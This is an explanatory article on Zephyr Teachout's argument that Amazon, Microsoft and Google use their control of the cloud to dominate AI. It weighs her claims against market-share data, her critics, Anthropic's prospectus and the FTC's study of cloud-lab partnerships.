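# Zephyr Teachout's argument that AI entrenches Big Tech monopoly power

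## Who Zephyr Teachout is and what she has written about AI

Zephyr Teachout is an American law professor, columnist and former candidate for public office who argues that a few large technology companies are using the power they already hold to take control of artificial intelligence. She mainly criticizes Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run most of the cloud, the large data centers from which other businesses rent computing power and storage, and also sell AI products that depend on it. Teachout made the case most fully in *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech* (2025), a column for the left-wing magazine The Nation. She wants the government to regulate the cloud as a public service and to separate its ownership from the businesses that run on it.

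Teachout's argument comes from the American anti-monopoly movement, whose members hold that concentrated private power threatens self-government, regardless of its effect on prices. That position is broader than antitrust law, the US statutes against monopolization and anticompetitive mergers, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. Teachout held this view for years before she wrote about AI, and most of what she says about AI follows from it.

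### From corruption to monopoly

Teachout teaches corporations, election law, antitrust and the prosecution of white-collar crime at Fordham Law School in New York, according to the Allard Prize's profile *Zephyr Teachout* (2024). These courses reflect the subject she has always worked on, the connection between corporate and political power. In 2014 she ran against Governor Andrew Cuomo in New York's Democratic primary with little money. She won 35 percent of the vote and more than 20 counties, HuffPost (2014) reported. The same year she published *Corruption in America*, a legal history that she meant as a long letter to the Supreme Court's conservative majority.

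*Break 'Em Up* followed in 2020. According to Fordham Law News's *New Book by Professor Zephyr Teachout Explores Corporate Threats to Democracy* (2020), Teachout argues that Google, Facebook and the chemicals company Bayer are turning from monopolists into political bodies that bend legislatures to their will and run private arbitration courts outside the US justice system. In one chapter, she tells readers that they don't need to boycott Amazon. Asked why in Publishers Weekly's *The New Antimonopoly Moment* (2020), she replied that avoiding such a company is "like boycotting public water", and that people should act as citizens who can change laws before they act as consumers.

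By 2017 Teachout was part of a circle around the former journalist Barry Lynn, who was then launching a think tank called the Open Markets Institute. The news article *Inside the new anti-trust battle against Google* (2017) lists her as part of Lynn's team, alongside Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. In her writing on AI, Teachout's column on the cloud takes its evidence from an Open Markets report.

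Her next book, *Anti-Monopoly: A Citizen's Guide*, is due from The New Press on 5 January 2027.

### Monopoly as private government

Teachout tells the history behind her view in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles* (2026), a feature for the 250th anniversary of American independence. She begins with the British East India Company, which in 1773 was deep in debt and had 17 million pounds of unsold tea in London warehouses. Parliament rescued it with the Tea Act, which by her account eliminated competition from American merchants. Colonists then threw 342 chests of tea into Boston Harbor. Teachout sees this as a protest against a company that already had armies, tax collectors and its own justice system in India.

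Teachout then turns from the company to the railroads, a century later. New laws had made it easy to form a corporation, and the new firms bought rivals, fixed rates, and cut prices to ruin competitors, then raised prices again. About 800,000 farmers organized in the Grange, and in 1873 the anti-monopolists issued a "Farmers' Declaration of Independence" that accused the railroads of tyranny. Teachout says this agitation led to the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which made railroads publish their prices and charge equal rates, and to the Sherman Act of 1890.

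Then the reformers split. Louis Brandeis, a future Supreme Court justice, and W.E.B. Du Bois, a founder of the civil-rights organization NAACP, wanted to break up monopolies and big banks and stop the same people from sitting on the boards of connected companies. Herbert Croly, author of *The Promise of American Life* (1909), influenced a rival camp around Theodore Roosevelt, which accepted giant corporations as the source of progress and wanted expert officials to direct them. Teachout sides with Brandeis. She sees the same dispute in the New Deal, which began with central planning and then turned to antitrust suits, with more in five years than in the previous fifty.

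The two camps overlap more than Teachout suggests. She counts the Interstate Commerce Act as an anti-monopoly victory, but it regulated the railroads' rates without breaking up the companies, which is close to what Croly wanted. Her plan for the cloud also combines the two approaches. It includes supervised rates and equal access, which a follower of Croly could accept, and a forced sale, which comes from Brandeis.

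In Teachout's account, antitrust suffered its great defeat around 1980. Big business promoted the idea that antitrust was "merely about prices, not power", economists of the Chicago School supplied the arguments, and Ronald Reagan's antitrust chief dismissed earlier law as "rubbish". By 2021, hundreds of thousands of mergers had followed. She calls today's opponents the "tech lords" and gives the example of Google, which controls search, online advertising, YouTube and a good part of the cloud. The feature never mentions AI by name. Its only link to AI is the data centers that local campaigners are trying to block. She calls these campaigners heirs of the Boston Tea Party.

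This is advocacy, and it argues quickly. Teachout links European fascism to cartels in a single sentence, for instance, without defending the claim. She and Khan had worked out the theory more carefully in their 2014 article *Market Structure and Political Law*. They sorted what large companies do into three things people usually expect of a government: setting policy, regulating markets and taxing. They added a fourth category, "dominance", for political effects that fit none of these. Bank of America and Exxon, they wrote, govern people's lives in a way that the local ice cream store does not. If that is right, lawmakers dealing with such a company can use the tools they have against political power as well as those they have against high prices.

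The theory also explains why Teachout writes little about the character of executives. In *So Long as Oligarchs Control the Public Square, There Will Be Corruption* (2025), a column mostly about media ownership, she notes that technology companies once praised for promising to resist Donald Trump now flatter him and receive tariff exceptions. She blames this on a structural flaw, and explicitly not on any failing of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company.

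### Why cheap AI would not satisfy her

She opposes the consumer welfare standard, which has dominated US courts since about 1980. Erik Hovenkamp, a Cornell law professor who defends the standard, defines it in *Economics or Populism?* (2026). A buyer's surplus is the most they would pay for a product, minus its price. Someone who values a glass of wine at $15 and pays $10 has a surplus of $5. Consumer welfare is the sum of these surpluses across a market. Under the standard, judges who cannot tell whether a business practice helps or harms competition should ask whether it leaves consumers better or worse off.

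Suppose an AI assistant is worth $30 a month to its user. With many competing sellers it costs $20, so the user gains $10. If one giant company with lower costs then takes over the market and charges $5, the gain rises to $25. By this measure, the user is better off under the monopoly. Teachout's objection would still apply, because the company could decide on what terms everyone else gets access, and a government that relied on it would hesitate to cross it. Her opening example illustrates this more clearly than her own explanation does. American colonists threw the East India Company's tea into the harbor even though the Tea Act had made it cheaper.

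The two sides disagree less than the movement's rhetoric suggests, though. Hovenkamp explains that the standard covers quality and innovation as well as price, and when the suspected firm is a buyer, it also considers harm to workers and suppliers. A cloud owner that shut out a rival AI company and so slowed innovation could fail both his test and hers. They disagree about a firm that grew large by selling something better or cheaper. US law does not punish monopoly power without anticompetitive conduct, and Hovenkamp thinks it should stay that way because penalizing size in effect penalizes growth. Teachout considers size itself a danger, and in *Break 'Em Up* she called for legal limits on it.

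In *Democracy and Law in the New American Antitrust* (2023), Teachout traces the dispute to people's different fears. Those who worry about private threats to freedom want simple public rules, less discretion for judges and a limited role for economic analysis of each case, while others see antitrust as a technical branch of economics.

### The critics and the movement's answer

Hovenkamp names Teachout repeatedly and challenges the link her theory depends on, between market concentration and political influence. He relies on work by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, who found no statistically significant correlation between how concentrated an industry is and how much it lobbies relative to its revenue. No Big Tech company was among the top twenty lobbyists for 1999 to 2017, while the National Association of Realtors, which represents an extremely fragmented trade, came second. By contrast,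 a study by Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti found that lobbying rises after mergers, and rises more when the merging firms are larger. Hovenkamp admits that the evidence consists of a handful of papers.

He also doubts that break-ups would help, because the courts protect companies' right to lobby together, and the pieces of a broken-up firm could pool their influence in a trade association. He argues that it would be better to regulate lobbying and campaign money directly, just as a town with speeding drivers near its school enforces its traffic laws instead of banning fast cars. He concedes that the Supreme Court has put obstacles in the way of campaign finance law too, but he expects antitrust rules with a political purpose to face the same obstacles.

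The lobbying figures test only part of Teachout's claim. The list of top lobbyists stops in 2017, before the AI boom, and lobbying is only one route to power. The main point of her article with Khan was that a company that sets the terms for everyone who trades in its market already governs to some extent, even without lobbying. Hovenkamp's complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. If the purpose is to protect democracy, it is unclear how many break-ups would be enough. A legal cap on size would give judges a clear rule, but the theory provides no basis for choosing the number.

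Noah Smith, an economics writer who for years supported stronger antitrust enforcement, makes a different complaint in *I'm kind of over the whole "Anti-monopoly" movement*, on his blog Noahpinion. He says the movement's leaders blame monopoly for nearly everything and treat critics as paid agents of business, while economists still disagree about how much market power has grown, if at all. He takes an example from Jonathan Chait's May 2026 article in The Atlantic. On a podcast in 2025, the columnist Ezra Klein asked Teachout which problems anti-monopoly policy could not solve. She offered racism, then added that there was a reason Frederick Douglass and Du Bois had been so concerned about monopoly. Smith allows that Chait may have picked the worst quotations. He also says AI has made him more worried about corporate power than he was a decade ago, so he objects more to the movement and its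 methods than to its concern about corporate power.

The movement's replies mostly restate its premise. The Open Markets Institute wrote in *Our response to the article, "The Antitrust Theory of Everything"* that economists generally agree that government policy helps to shape markets, and so policy should protect liberty and democracy and build a more resilient economy. In *Barry Lynn Responds to The Atlantic*, Lynn accused Chait of misrepresenting its work. *The Twilight of the Technocrats' Monopoly on Antitrust?*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, makes a better argument. It argues that a market economy needs extensive state action, so the goals of antitrust are "unavoidably political", and consumer welfare is a political choice like any other. That fairly answers anyone who calls the consumer welfare standard neutral, but it doesn't show that concentration produces political power, which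 is what Hovenkamp asked for.

### Her texts on AI

Teachout first wrote about AI in the context of the workplace. In 2022 The New York Review of Books published her essay on the surveillance of employees, which she discussed with Daniel Drake in *Live in Fragments No Longer*. Later that year, in *Cyborgs on the Highways*, she reviewed a study of long-haul trucking by Karen Levy, a professor at Cornell. Teachout had herself ridden along with truckers and slept in the back of the cab. She then published an article on pay set by algorithm in a special issue of the journal Politics & Society, introduced by the political scientist Steven Vogel. From 2025 she turned to the infrastructure that AI runs on and the people who pay for it.

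| Date | Venue | Title | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2022 | The New York Review of Books | *The Boss Will See You Now* | AI, wearable devices and Covid are driving a new wave of worker surveillance |
| 2022 | The New York Review of Books, online | *Live in Fragments No Longer* | Interview about that essay |
| 8 December 2022 | The American Prospect | *Cyborgs on the Highways* | New rules and AI are changing truckers' work |
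| 2023 | Politics & Society | *Algorithmic Personalized Wages* | Employers can use data on each worker to set pay individually |
| 16 June 2025 | The Nation | *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech* | Three cloud companies are using their dominance to shut out competition in AI |
| 15 October 2025 | The Nation | *So Long as Oligarchs Control the Public Square, There Will Be Corruption* | Calls for opposition to Big Tech data centers; does not discuss AI itself |
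| 9 April 2026 | The Nation | *Americans Are Being Bled Dry by Hidden Taxes* | Blames three "private taxes" for high electricity costs |
| 29 June 2026 | The Nation | *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles* | Places "tech lords" and data-center fights in a 250-year history |
| 5 January 2027 (forthcoming) | The New Press | *Anti-Monopoly: A Citizen's Guide* | The publisher promises a range "from AI to agriculture" |

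AI is a small part of Teachout's work. She has published twelve pieces in The Nation since February 2025 (ten listed on her author page and two newer), and only the June 2025 column mentions AI in its headline or summary. Others deal with tariffs, free speech, New York's climate policy and Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Her newsletter, The Antimonopolist, offers "occasional thoughts" on anti-monopoly campaigns around the country, according to its listing on the publishing platform Ghost. In the publisher's description, the heroes of her new book include Khan and a blueberry farmer who fought the berry company Driscoll's, as well as Doha Mekki, whom the publisher credits with beating Google. Teachout's direct argument about who controls AI therefore rests mainly on one column of about a thousand words, supported by the Open Markets report.

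## Her case that owning the cloud gives three firms control of AI

Teachout's June 2025 column in The Nation, whose headline ends "We're Lost in the Cloud", begins by contrasting the flat, fertile land along the Hudson River, where large estates led to hierarchical local government, with the stony hills of Vermont, where smallholders ran their affairs through town meetings. The soil made some kinds of politics easier than others, and she thinks computing infrastructure now has the same effect. In her view, people miss this because they talk about AI as an abstract force or repeat Barack Obama's and Noam Chomsky's claim that technology is a neutral tool.

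AI runs on servers in data centers, she continues, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control "over two-thirds" of the cloud market. She says they protect that position by keeping prices opaque, charging customers different amounts for the same service, making it needlessly hard to switch providers, and pressuring users of their other platforms to take their cloud services. They also use it for foreclosure in AI, which means shutting rivals out of a market by denying them something they need or charging them more for it. She concludes that a company that owns the infrastructure and also runs services on it has an "untenable conflict of interest".

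Teachout gives one sentence to the most important step in her argument, the one from the cloud to AI. She writes mainly about stored data, but companies that develop leading AI models mostly rent compute, the processing power they need to train and run those models, which comes largely from specialized chips. A cloud owner that also sells AI can decide how much compute a rival gets and at what price.

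Teachout says the three firms have privileged access to information, which she calls the most valuable input of the modern economy. She gives no example of a cloud owner training a model on its customers' files, and storing those files does not by itself give the owner the right to use them.

The firms also distribute AI through their other products. Amazon designs chips, runs the largest cloud, offers its own AI models and controls shopping and smart-home products in which people use AI, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology. A lab with a better model would still need access to those products.

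### The report behind the column

Teachout draws on the Open Markets Institute's report *Engineering the Cloud Commons*. Max von Thun and Claire Lavin of the institute's European branch published it on 13 May 2025, a month before Teachout's column, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) also cites it. Teachout takes the list of tactics, the barriers to entry and the remedies from the report, but the comparison with land and the attack on neutrality are her own.

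Teachout writes that the three companies are already foreclosing competition, which goes further than the Open Markets Institute's summary of its findings. In that summary, the institute writes that concentration lets a handful of giants "steer the trajectory of innovation" in AI, and that US antitrust officials warned in 2023 that existing monopolies had a "leg up" because of their computing power and data. A head start is much easier to show than foreclosure, and Teachout names no lab that lost access to the cloud or paid more for it than the cloud owner's own AI division.

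She once had a formal link to Barry Lynn's circle. New America, a Washington think tank, lists her as a former senior fellow in its Open Markets program, from which the Open Markets Institute grew. The institute's *Our People* page does not list her among its staff, fellows and board members, and her column does not mention the connection. The connection doesn't make the report wrong, but the report can't count as independent confirmation of her views, because it comes from a circle she has worked in for years.

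### How much of the cloud the three firms hold

"Over two-thirds" is correct for public cloud, the services on shared machines that any customer can rent, but slightly high for the whole cloud infrastructure market. The usual figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. For the first quarter of 2025, TelecomTV's *AI-fuelled cloud services sector soars in Q1 to almost $94bn* gives the three companies shares that add up to 63 percent of the whole market. They had 68 percent of public cloud, which is probably the figure Teachout had in mind.

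Later figures have stayed close to this. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the three firms' combined share at 63 percent for the third quarter of 2025, although their rounded shares add up to 62. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives a combined share of 67 percent for the second quarter of 2026, but the individual shares it lists add up to only 63, perhaps because the article mixes the two measures. The latest figures are in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

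| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Sum | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 29% | 22% | 12% | 63% | TelecomTV |
| Q3 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 62% | Synergy Research Group |
| Q2 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% | CRN |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% | Haranas |

The group's share has barely moved, but its members are taking business from one another. Amazon lost three points in a year and Google gained three. The market doubled in two years to $168 billion a quarter. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought the AI lab xAI earlier in 2026, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time with 3 percent, as did Anthropic with 2 percent. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

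The three firms' position is stronger than the table suggests. They hold 72 percent of the cloud market in Europe, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU Needs to Do to Challenge Big Tech Cloud Dominance*. Synergy's figures also count only what customers spend, so they leave out compute that Google or Microsoft keeps for its own AI products and that rival labs cannot get.

### What a landlord could do to a lab

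An invented example shows how foreclosure by price would work. A lab earns $100 and spends $60 of it on compute, which it rents from a cloud company that sells a competing AI model. The lab's other costs are $30, so it makes a $10 profit. If the cloud company raises its price by 20 percent, the lab pays $72 for compute and loses $2. The cloud company can charge its own AI division the same higher price without hurting itself, because the money stays within the company.

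These numbers are close to real ones. Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock offering in October 2026, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion, or about $48 of every $100. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter. If compute took the same share of revenue in that quarter, a rise of roughly 23 percent in its price would eliminate the margin.

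In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the danger in much the same terms as Teachout. Its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors and investors. It warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may learn things about its business that help them compete. This is better evidence for her view than anything in her column, because it comes from a customer with no stake in the anti-monopoly movement. However, companies list in a prospectus whatever might go wrong, and Anthropic does not say there that any supplier has done this.

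A real lab would also have several ways to respond to a price increase that the example leaves out. It could raise its own prices, or hold its cloud provider to a long contract. If it could move half its computing to another cloud at the old price, its bill would rise by only $6 and it would keep a profit of $4. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work over several clouds and four kinds of chips, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier. It has signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, and has begun leasing data centers from other partners at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. But Anthropic is very rich, and a small lab that has built its software around one provider's tools would find it much harder to leave.

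The cloud company would also lose at least $60 of sales if the lab failed or left, and would gain overall only if enough of the lab's customers switched to its own AI product. Some of those customers would go to the other two large cloud companies instead. Foreclosure is most plausible when compute is scarce, because the cloud company can then rent the same machines to somebody else the next day, and the lab has no other supplier to turn to. Forlini quotes Anthropic describing the compute market as "intensely competitive", meaning that buyers are competing for supply.

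### Does AI tend toward monopoly anyway?

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make the academic case for concern in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe AI as a stack of markets, with chips at the bottom, then the cloud, then models and the applications built on them, and find concentration throughout. Their critics Goldstein and Salib summarize the argument about models in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). Models seem to be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, because training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. Users also generate data that improves the model and attracts more users.

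Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are about $1 billion to train a leading model, perhaps $5 billion to run it for its users, and more than $13 billion in annual revenue. One firm serving everyone would then spend $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model and split the users would spend $7 billion in total. Under the strict definition that is still a natural monopoly, but the saving is too small to keep a competitor out.

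They also argue that a lead in AI does not last. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million, though critics objected that the figure leaves out the research behind it. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves about every eight months. They also don't think that user data keeps the leader ahead. Labs now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This method depends more on well-designed problems than on a large number of users.

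Their best historical example counts directly against Teachout's argument. In 2017 Google had money and industrial-scale computing, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

But Goldstein and Salib deliberately limit their argument to models. They agree that the markets for chips and cloud services look "substantially more" concentrated than the market for models, but they take no position on how those markets will develop. They also leave out vertical integration, where one company owns several layers, because they find its effects hard to predict, whereas Teachout's whole complaint is about vertical integration. She writes that high capital costs and barriers to entry make concentration "very likely, though not inevitable", and she blames the companies' conduct for the rest rather than claiming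 that the cloud is a natural monopoly.

Parts of Goldstein and Salib's essay support Teachout's case. They sketch a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and compete so hard that they keep only 1 percent as profit. If compute were most of their cost, a rise of little more than 1 percent in its price would eliminate the profit of any company that couldn't pass it on. Stronger competition among the AI companies would therefore leave them less able to resist price increases by cloud providers. Goldstein and Salib also note that a firm with market power elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains.

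### The rankings of late 2026

Nine years after Google's head start, the two top-ranked models still come from companies that own none of the three big clouds. The independent tester Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), ranked Google's new model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Sebastian Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them on their own machines, trail the leaders by some months.

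If Teachout means that the cloud owners can already keep rivals from building the best AI, these results are strong evidence against her. Any foreclosure so far has been too weak to stop two of their customers from beating them. The rankings are much weaker evidence about who controls the infrastructure. Anthropic reached first place while renting from all three companies, and the rankings don't show what a lab paid, how long it waited for capacity or what it promised in return. Similarly, open-weight models free a business from depending on a particular lab, but it still has to run the model somewhere, and for the largest models that usually means a data center.

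The prices each cloud company charges outside labs and its own AI division, together with its records of who got chips during shortages, could settle the matter. The companies keep most of this information private, which is part of what Teachout means by opaque pricing.

### Failure, dependence and speech

Apart from competition between labs, Teachout worries about how much society depends on the three companies. If one of them collapsed, she writes, hospitals might close and businesses could face disaster. She considers society more dependent on them than on the big banks, and says that they know it and can use it to dictate policy. The Open Markets Institute offers the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as a warning. The outage shows how far a fault at one common supplier can spread, but it doesn't show that the clouds are fragile, because CrowdStrike sells security software and is not one of the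 three cloud owners.

Teachout adds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have already suppressed some speech and amplified other speech, and that owning the cloud means owning data related to speech. She gives no examples. The worry is reasonable, since a publisher relies on the company hosting its website to keep it online. But this would be true of any host, including a small one, and it becomes a monopoly problem only when a publisher that loses one host can't find another.

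### Regulation and a forced sale

Teachout wants supervised rates and equal access, which are forms of public-utility regulation. The forced sale she proposes would impose structural separation, which bars a company that owns essential infrastructure from also owning businesses that depend on it. The Open Markets Institute wants a dedicated regulator to audit and stress-test cloud providers, and to require them to make their services work together and let customers move their data elsewhere.

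The invented lab shows why she wants both regulation and a forced sale. A rule requiring equal terms would not save the lab, because the cloud company could charge its own AI division $72 too and lose nothing. A regulator with power over rates could refuse the increase. A forced sale would remove the motive for it, since an independent cloud company gains nothing when a lab fails. But that company could still overcharge everyone, so regulation would have to continue after the sale. The sale would do little about system failure, because an independent Amazon cloud would be just as large and the same hospitals would depend on it. The stress tests and the right to move data matter more for that problem.

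The report's third recommendation, which Teachout leaves out, is that governments buy less from the three companies and pay for some public computing for researchers, start-ups and others. This would do less than a forced sale, but it needs no court case, and a government could start with its next contract. *Taming the Hyperscalers*, a later Open Markets Institute brief on Europe, describes "functional" separation as a milder alternative to full separation of ownership. A company would generally keep its cloud but have to run it at arm's length.

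Goldstein and Salib think utility regulation would be a disaster for AI models, because a regulator would have to decide in advance what a good product is, in a field where even the experts disagree about what comes next. Teachout wants to regulate the cloud beneath the models, where this objection is weaker because electricity, floor space and computing time are easier to define than intelligence. But a regulator would still have to set fair rates for machines that are superseded within a few years, and set them high enough that companies keep building. Separation might also reduce competition in chips. Google designs its own AI chips, which Goldstein and Salib count as a challenge to Nvidia's near-monopoly. An independent Google cloud might not have developed those chips without Google's own models to run on them.

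All these proposals rest on the precedent of the railroads, which gave secret preferential rates to big customers such as Standard Oil until the law stopped them. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* supports extending that precedent to the cloud, but concedes that nobody has successfully applied public-utility law to a new industry in decades.

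## Investment and distribution deals between large technology firms and AI labs

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to the leading AI labs and own shares in them. Teachout does not appear to have commented publicly on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, or on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. None of the pieces on her author page at The Nation is about these deals. She discussed corporate consolidation on a podcast in July 2026, but Heer (2026), in *Fighting Monopoly Power*, singles out Paramount's merger with Warner Bros. from that conversation.

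Teachout objects to companies that own infrastructure and also run services on it. One can infer that she would probably see these deals as deepening that conflict of interest and amounting to consolidation, because a cloud company that buys part of a lab becomes its supplier, competitor and shareholder at once. Her allies at the Open Markets Institute have criticized the deals directly, and so did Lina Khan as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

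### How a deal works

A leading lab needs more compute than a young company can usually pay for. A cloud company offers the lab cash or computing credit and receives shares or a portion of future profits. The lab also promises to spend a set amount on the investor's cloud. The contract may also let the investor build the lab's models into its own products, sell them to its cloud customers, or act as the lab's only cloud supplier.

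In September 2023, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, according to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Amazon's first investment in Anthropic was also $4 billion, so Amazon gets that amount back as revenue and keeps the shares. If supplying a dollar's worth of computing costs Amazon 60 cents (an invented figure), it spends $2.4 billion on supplying the service. The FTC's staff call this arrangement "circular spending". It is one of two financial loops inflating an AI bubble, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

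One cloud company said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate and handled by different teams. Internal documents the FTC obtained suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed the lab's cloud spending first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it risked little because, if the lab defaulted, the company could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself.

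### The evidence for consolidation

The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) came out two days before OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. It argued that a handful of companies were positioned to control AI because they were exploiting existing monopolies and "aggressively co-opting other actors". A later Open Markets Institute report lists exclusive partnerships among the main threats to competition in AI.

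The FTC had better evidence because it can compel companies to answer. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet to supply information about their partnerships. By the time the staff reported a year later, Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. To protect trade secrets, the report often doesn't name the company behind a document.

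The contracts gave the investors more than a financial interest. At least one investor received advance notice of the lab's important decisions. One contract in effect stopped a lab from releasing a new model on its own until the model was available on the investor's cloud. Another investor could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

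These documents provide the examples of privileged access to information that are missing from Teachout's column. However, they cover only labs that agreed to share the information, not the ordinary cloud customers she had in mind.

The evidence that the deals hurt other labs is weaker. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed compute in short bursts and could not sign long contracts. AI developers reported waiting months for chips that year. FTC staff describe it only as a possibility that an investor would limit compute for labs other than its partner. A chip shortage would have caused the same waits even if no cloud company had owned shares in a lab.

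A cloud company's minority stake in a lab does little to protect that lab from price increases. In the invented example of the lab that spends $60 on compute, a 20 percent price increase brings the cloud company another $12. If the cloud company owns 12 percent of the lab, its share of the lost profit is only $1.44, so it gains $10.56 overall as long as the lab remains a customer. The stake also gives the cloud company a new reason to treat other labs worse, since it would gain if their customers moved to the lab it partly owns.

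Investors may also compete less hard themselves. Executives at one cloud company agreed that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense when they had already invested in a partner, in which case the deal removes a competitor. But other documents show one company treating its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. That kind of deal helps the investor become a competitor by using what it has learned from the lab.

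Three other deals from 2024, which the FTC's staff mention only in passing, look more like consolidation than the partnerships do. After Microsoft's deal with the AI start-up Inflection, Inflection's chief executive took charge of Microsoft's AI division. The head of Adept moved to Amazon after a similar deal. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in its deal with Character.AI, whose chief executive became one of three people leading work on the Gemini models. In each case, one of the three cloud companies hired the leader of a possible rival without a conventional takeover.

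When the FTC released the report, Khan said it showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Her staff were more cautious, making no finding that anyone had broken the law and saying that judging the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their study. Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the report, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* he advised readers to skip the section on possible harms, or to read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about an industry. But he shared much of Khan's concern, and wanted the FTC to make sure that Big Tech does not control AI innovators in order to blunt a competitive threat.

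### Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

Microsoft's investment originally came with no governance rights, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2024). When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff. The board took Altman back within days, and Microsoft then gained a non-voting observer's seat. According to The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga*, Microsoft was "really calling the shots" and would keep its exclusive access to OpenAI's technology.

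Regulators in Europe examined whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. *Comments to the UK’s Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft’s Partnership* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argued that the partnership did not meet the British legal test for a merger. The authority reached the same conclusion in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to investigate. In 2024 the European Commission had also concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

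These decisions weaken the claim that Microsoft was in control, but they have little bearing on Teachout's concern. The test in merger law is whether one company has gained enough power over another's decisions for the two to count as combined. A supplier can have great power over a customer without controlling it, and the British finding of material influence since 2019 fits that description. Teachout's proposed remedy, structural separation, would not require proof of control.

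Later events weaken the claim that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Groza (2025), in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, dates the loosening of the relationship to June 2024. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat that July, and in March 2025 OpenAI announced a $12 billion deal with CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI's executives had considered publicly accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior. According to ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*, the companies were arguing about Microsoft's future stake and its control over OpenAI's compute. The dispute suggests that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not fully control it.

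When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would hold about 27 percent of the new for-profit company, though later share sales may have reduced that stake. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI can now buy compute elsewhere without offering Microsoft the contract first, but Microsoft is still one of its largest suppliers and a major shareholder.

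### Money for challengers

Defenders of the deals argue that Big Tech might face fewer challengers without them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* finds OpenAI's argument that it needs private capital persuasive, because chips, data centers and engineers cost so much. But it adds that the firms able to finance AI on this scale already dominate technology markets.

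Barnett (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, discusses several ordinary business reasons for the partnerships. The partners can divide the labor, with the platform supplying computing and customers and the lab supplying research. A cloud company can also hedge by owning part of an outside lab in case its own models disappoint, or seed future demand by funding young companies that may grow into customers. A company with these motives wants its partner to succeed, but it has no such interest in the labs it hasn't invested in, which are the most exposed to foreclosure.

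Anthropic is an example of how far a challenger can get with investment from large technology firms. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to it, with $10 billion provided immediately and $30 billion dependent on Anthropic meeting certain conditions, according to *The $73 Billion Hedge* (scenarica, 2026). Amazon added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. By October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. The argument that a lab has no alternative to Big Tech was much stronger for Anthropic in 2023, when it was small, than it is today.

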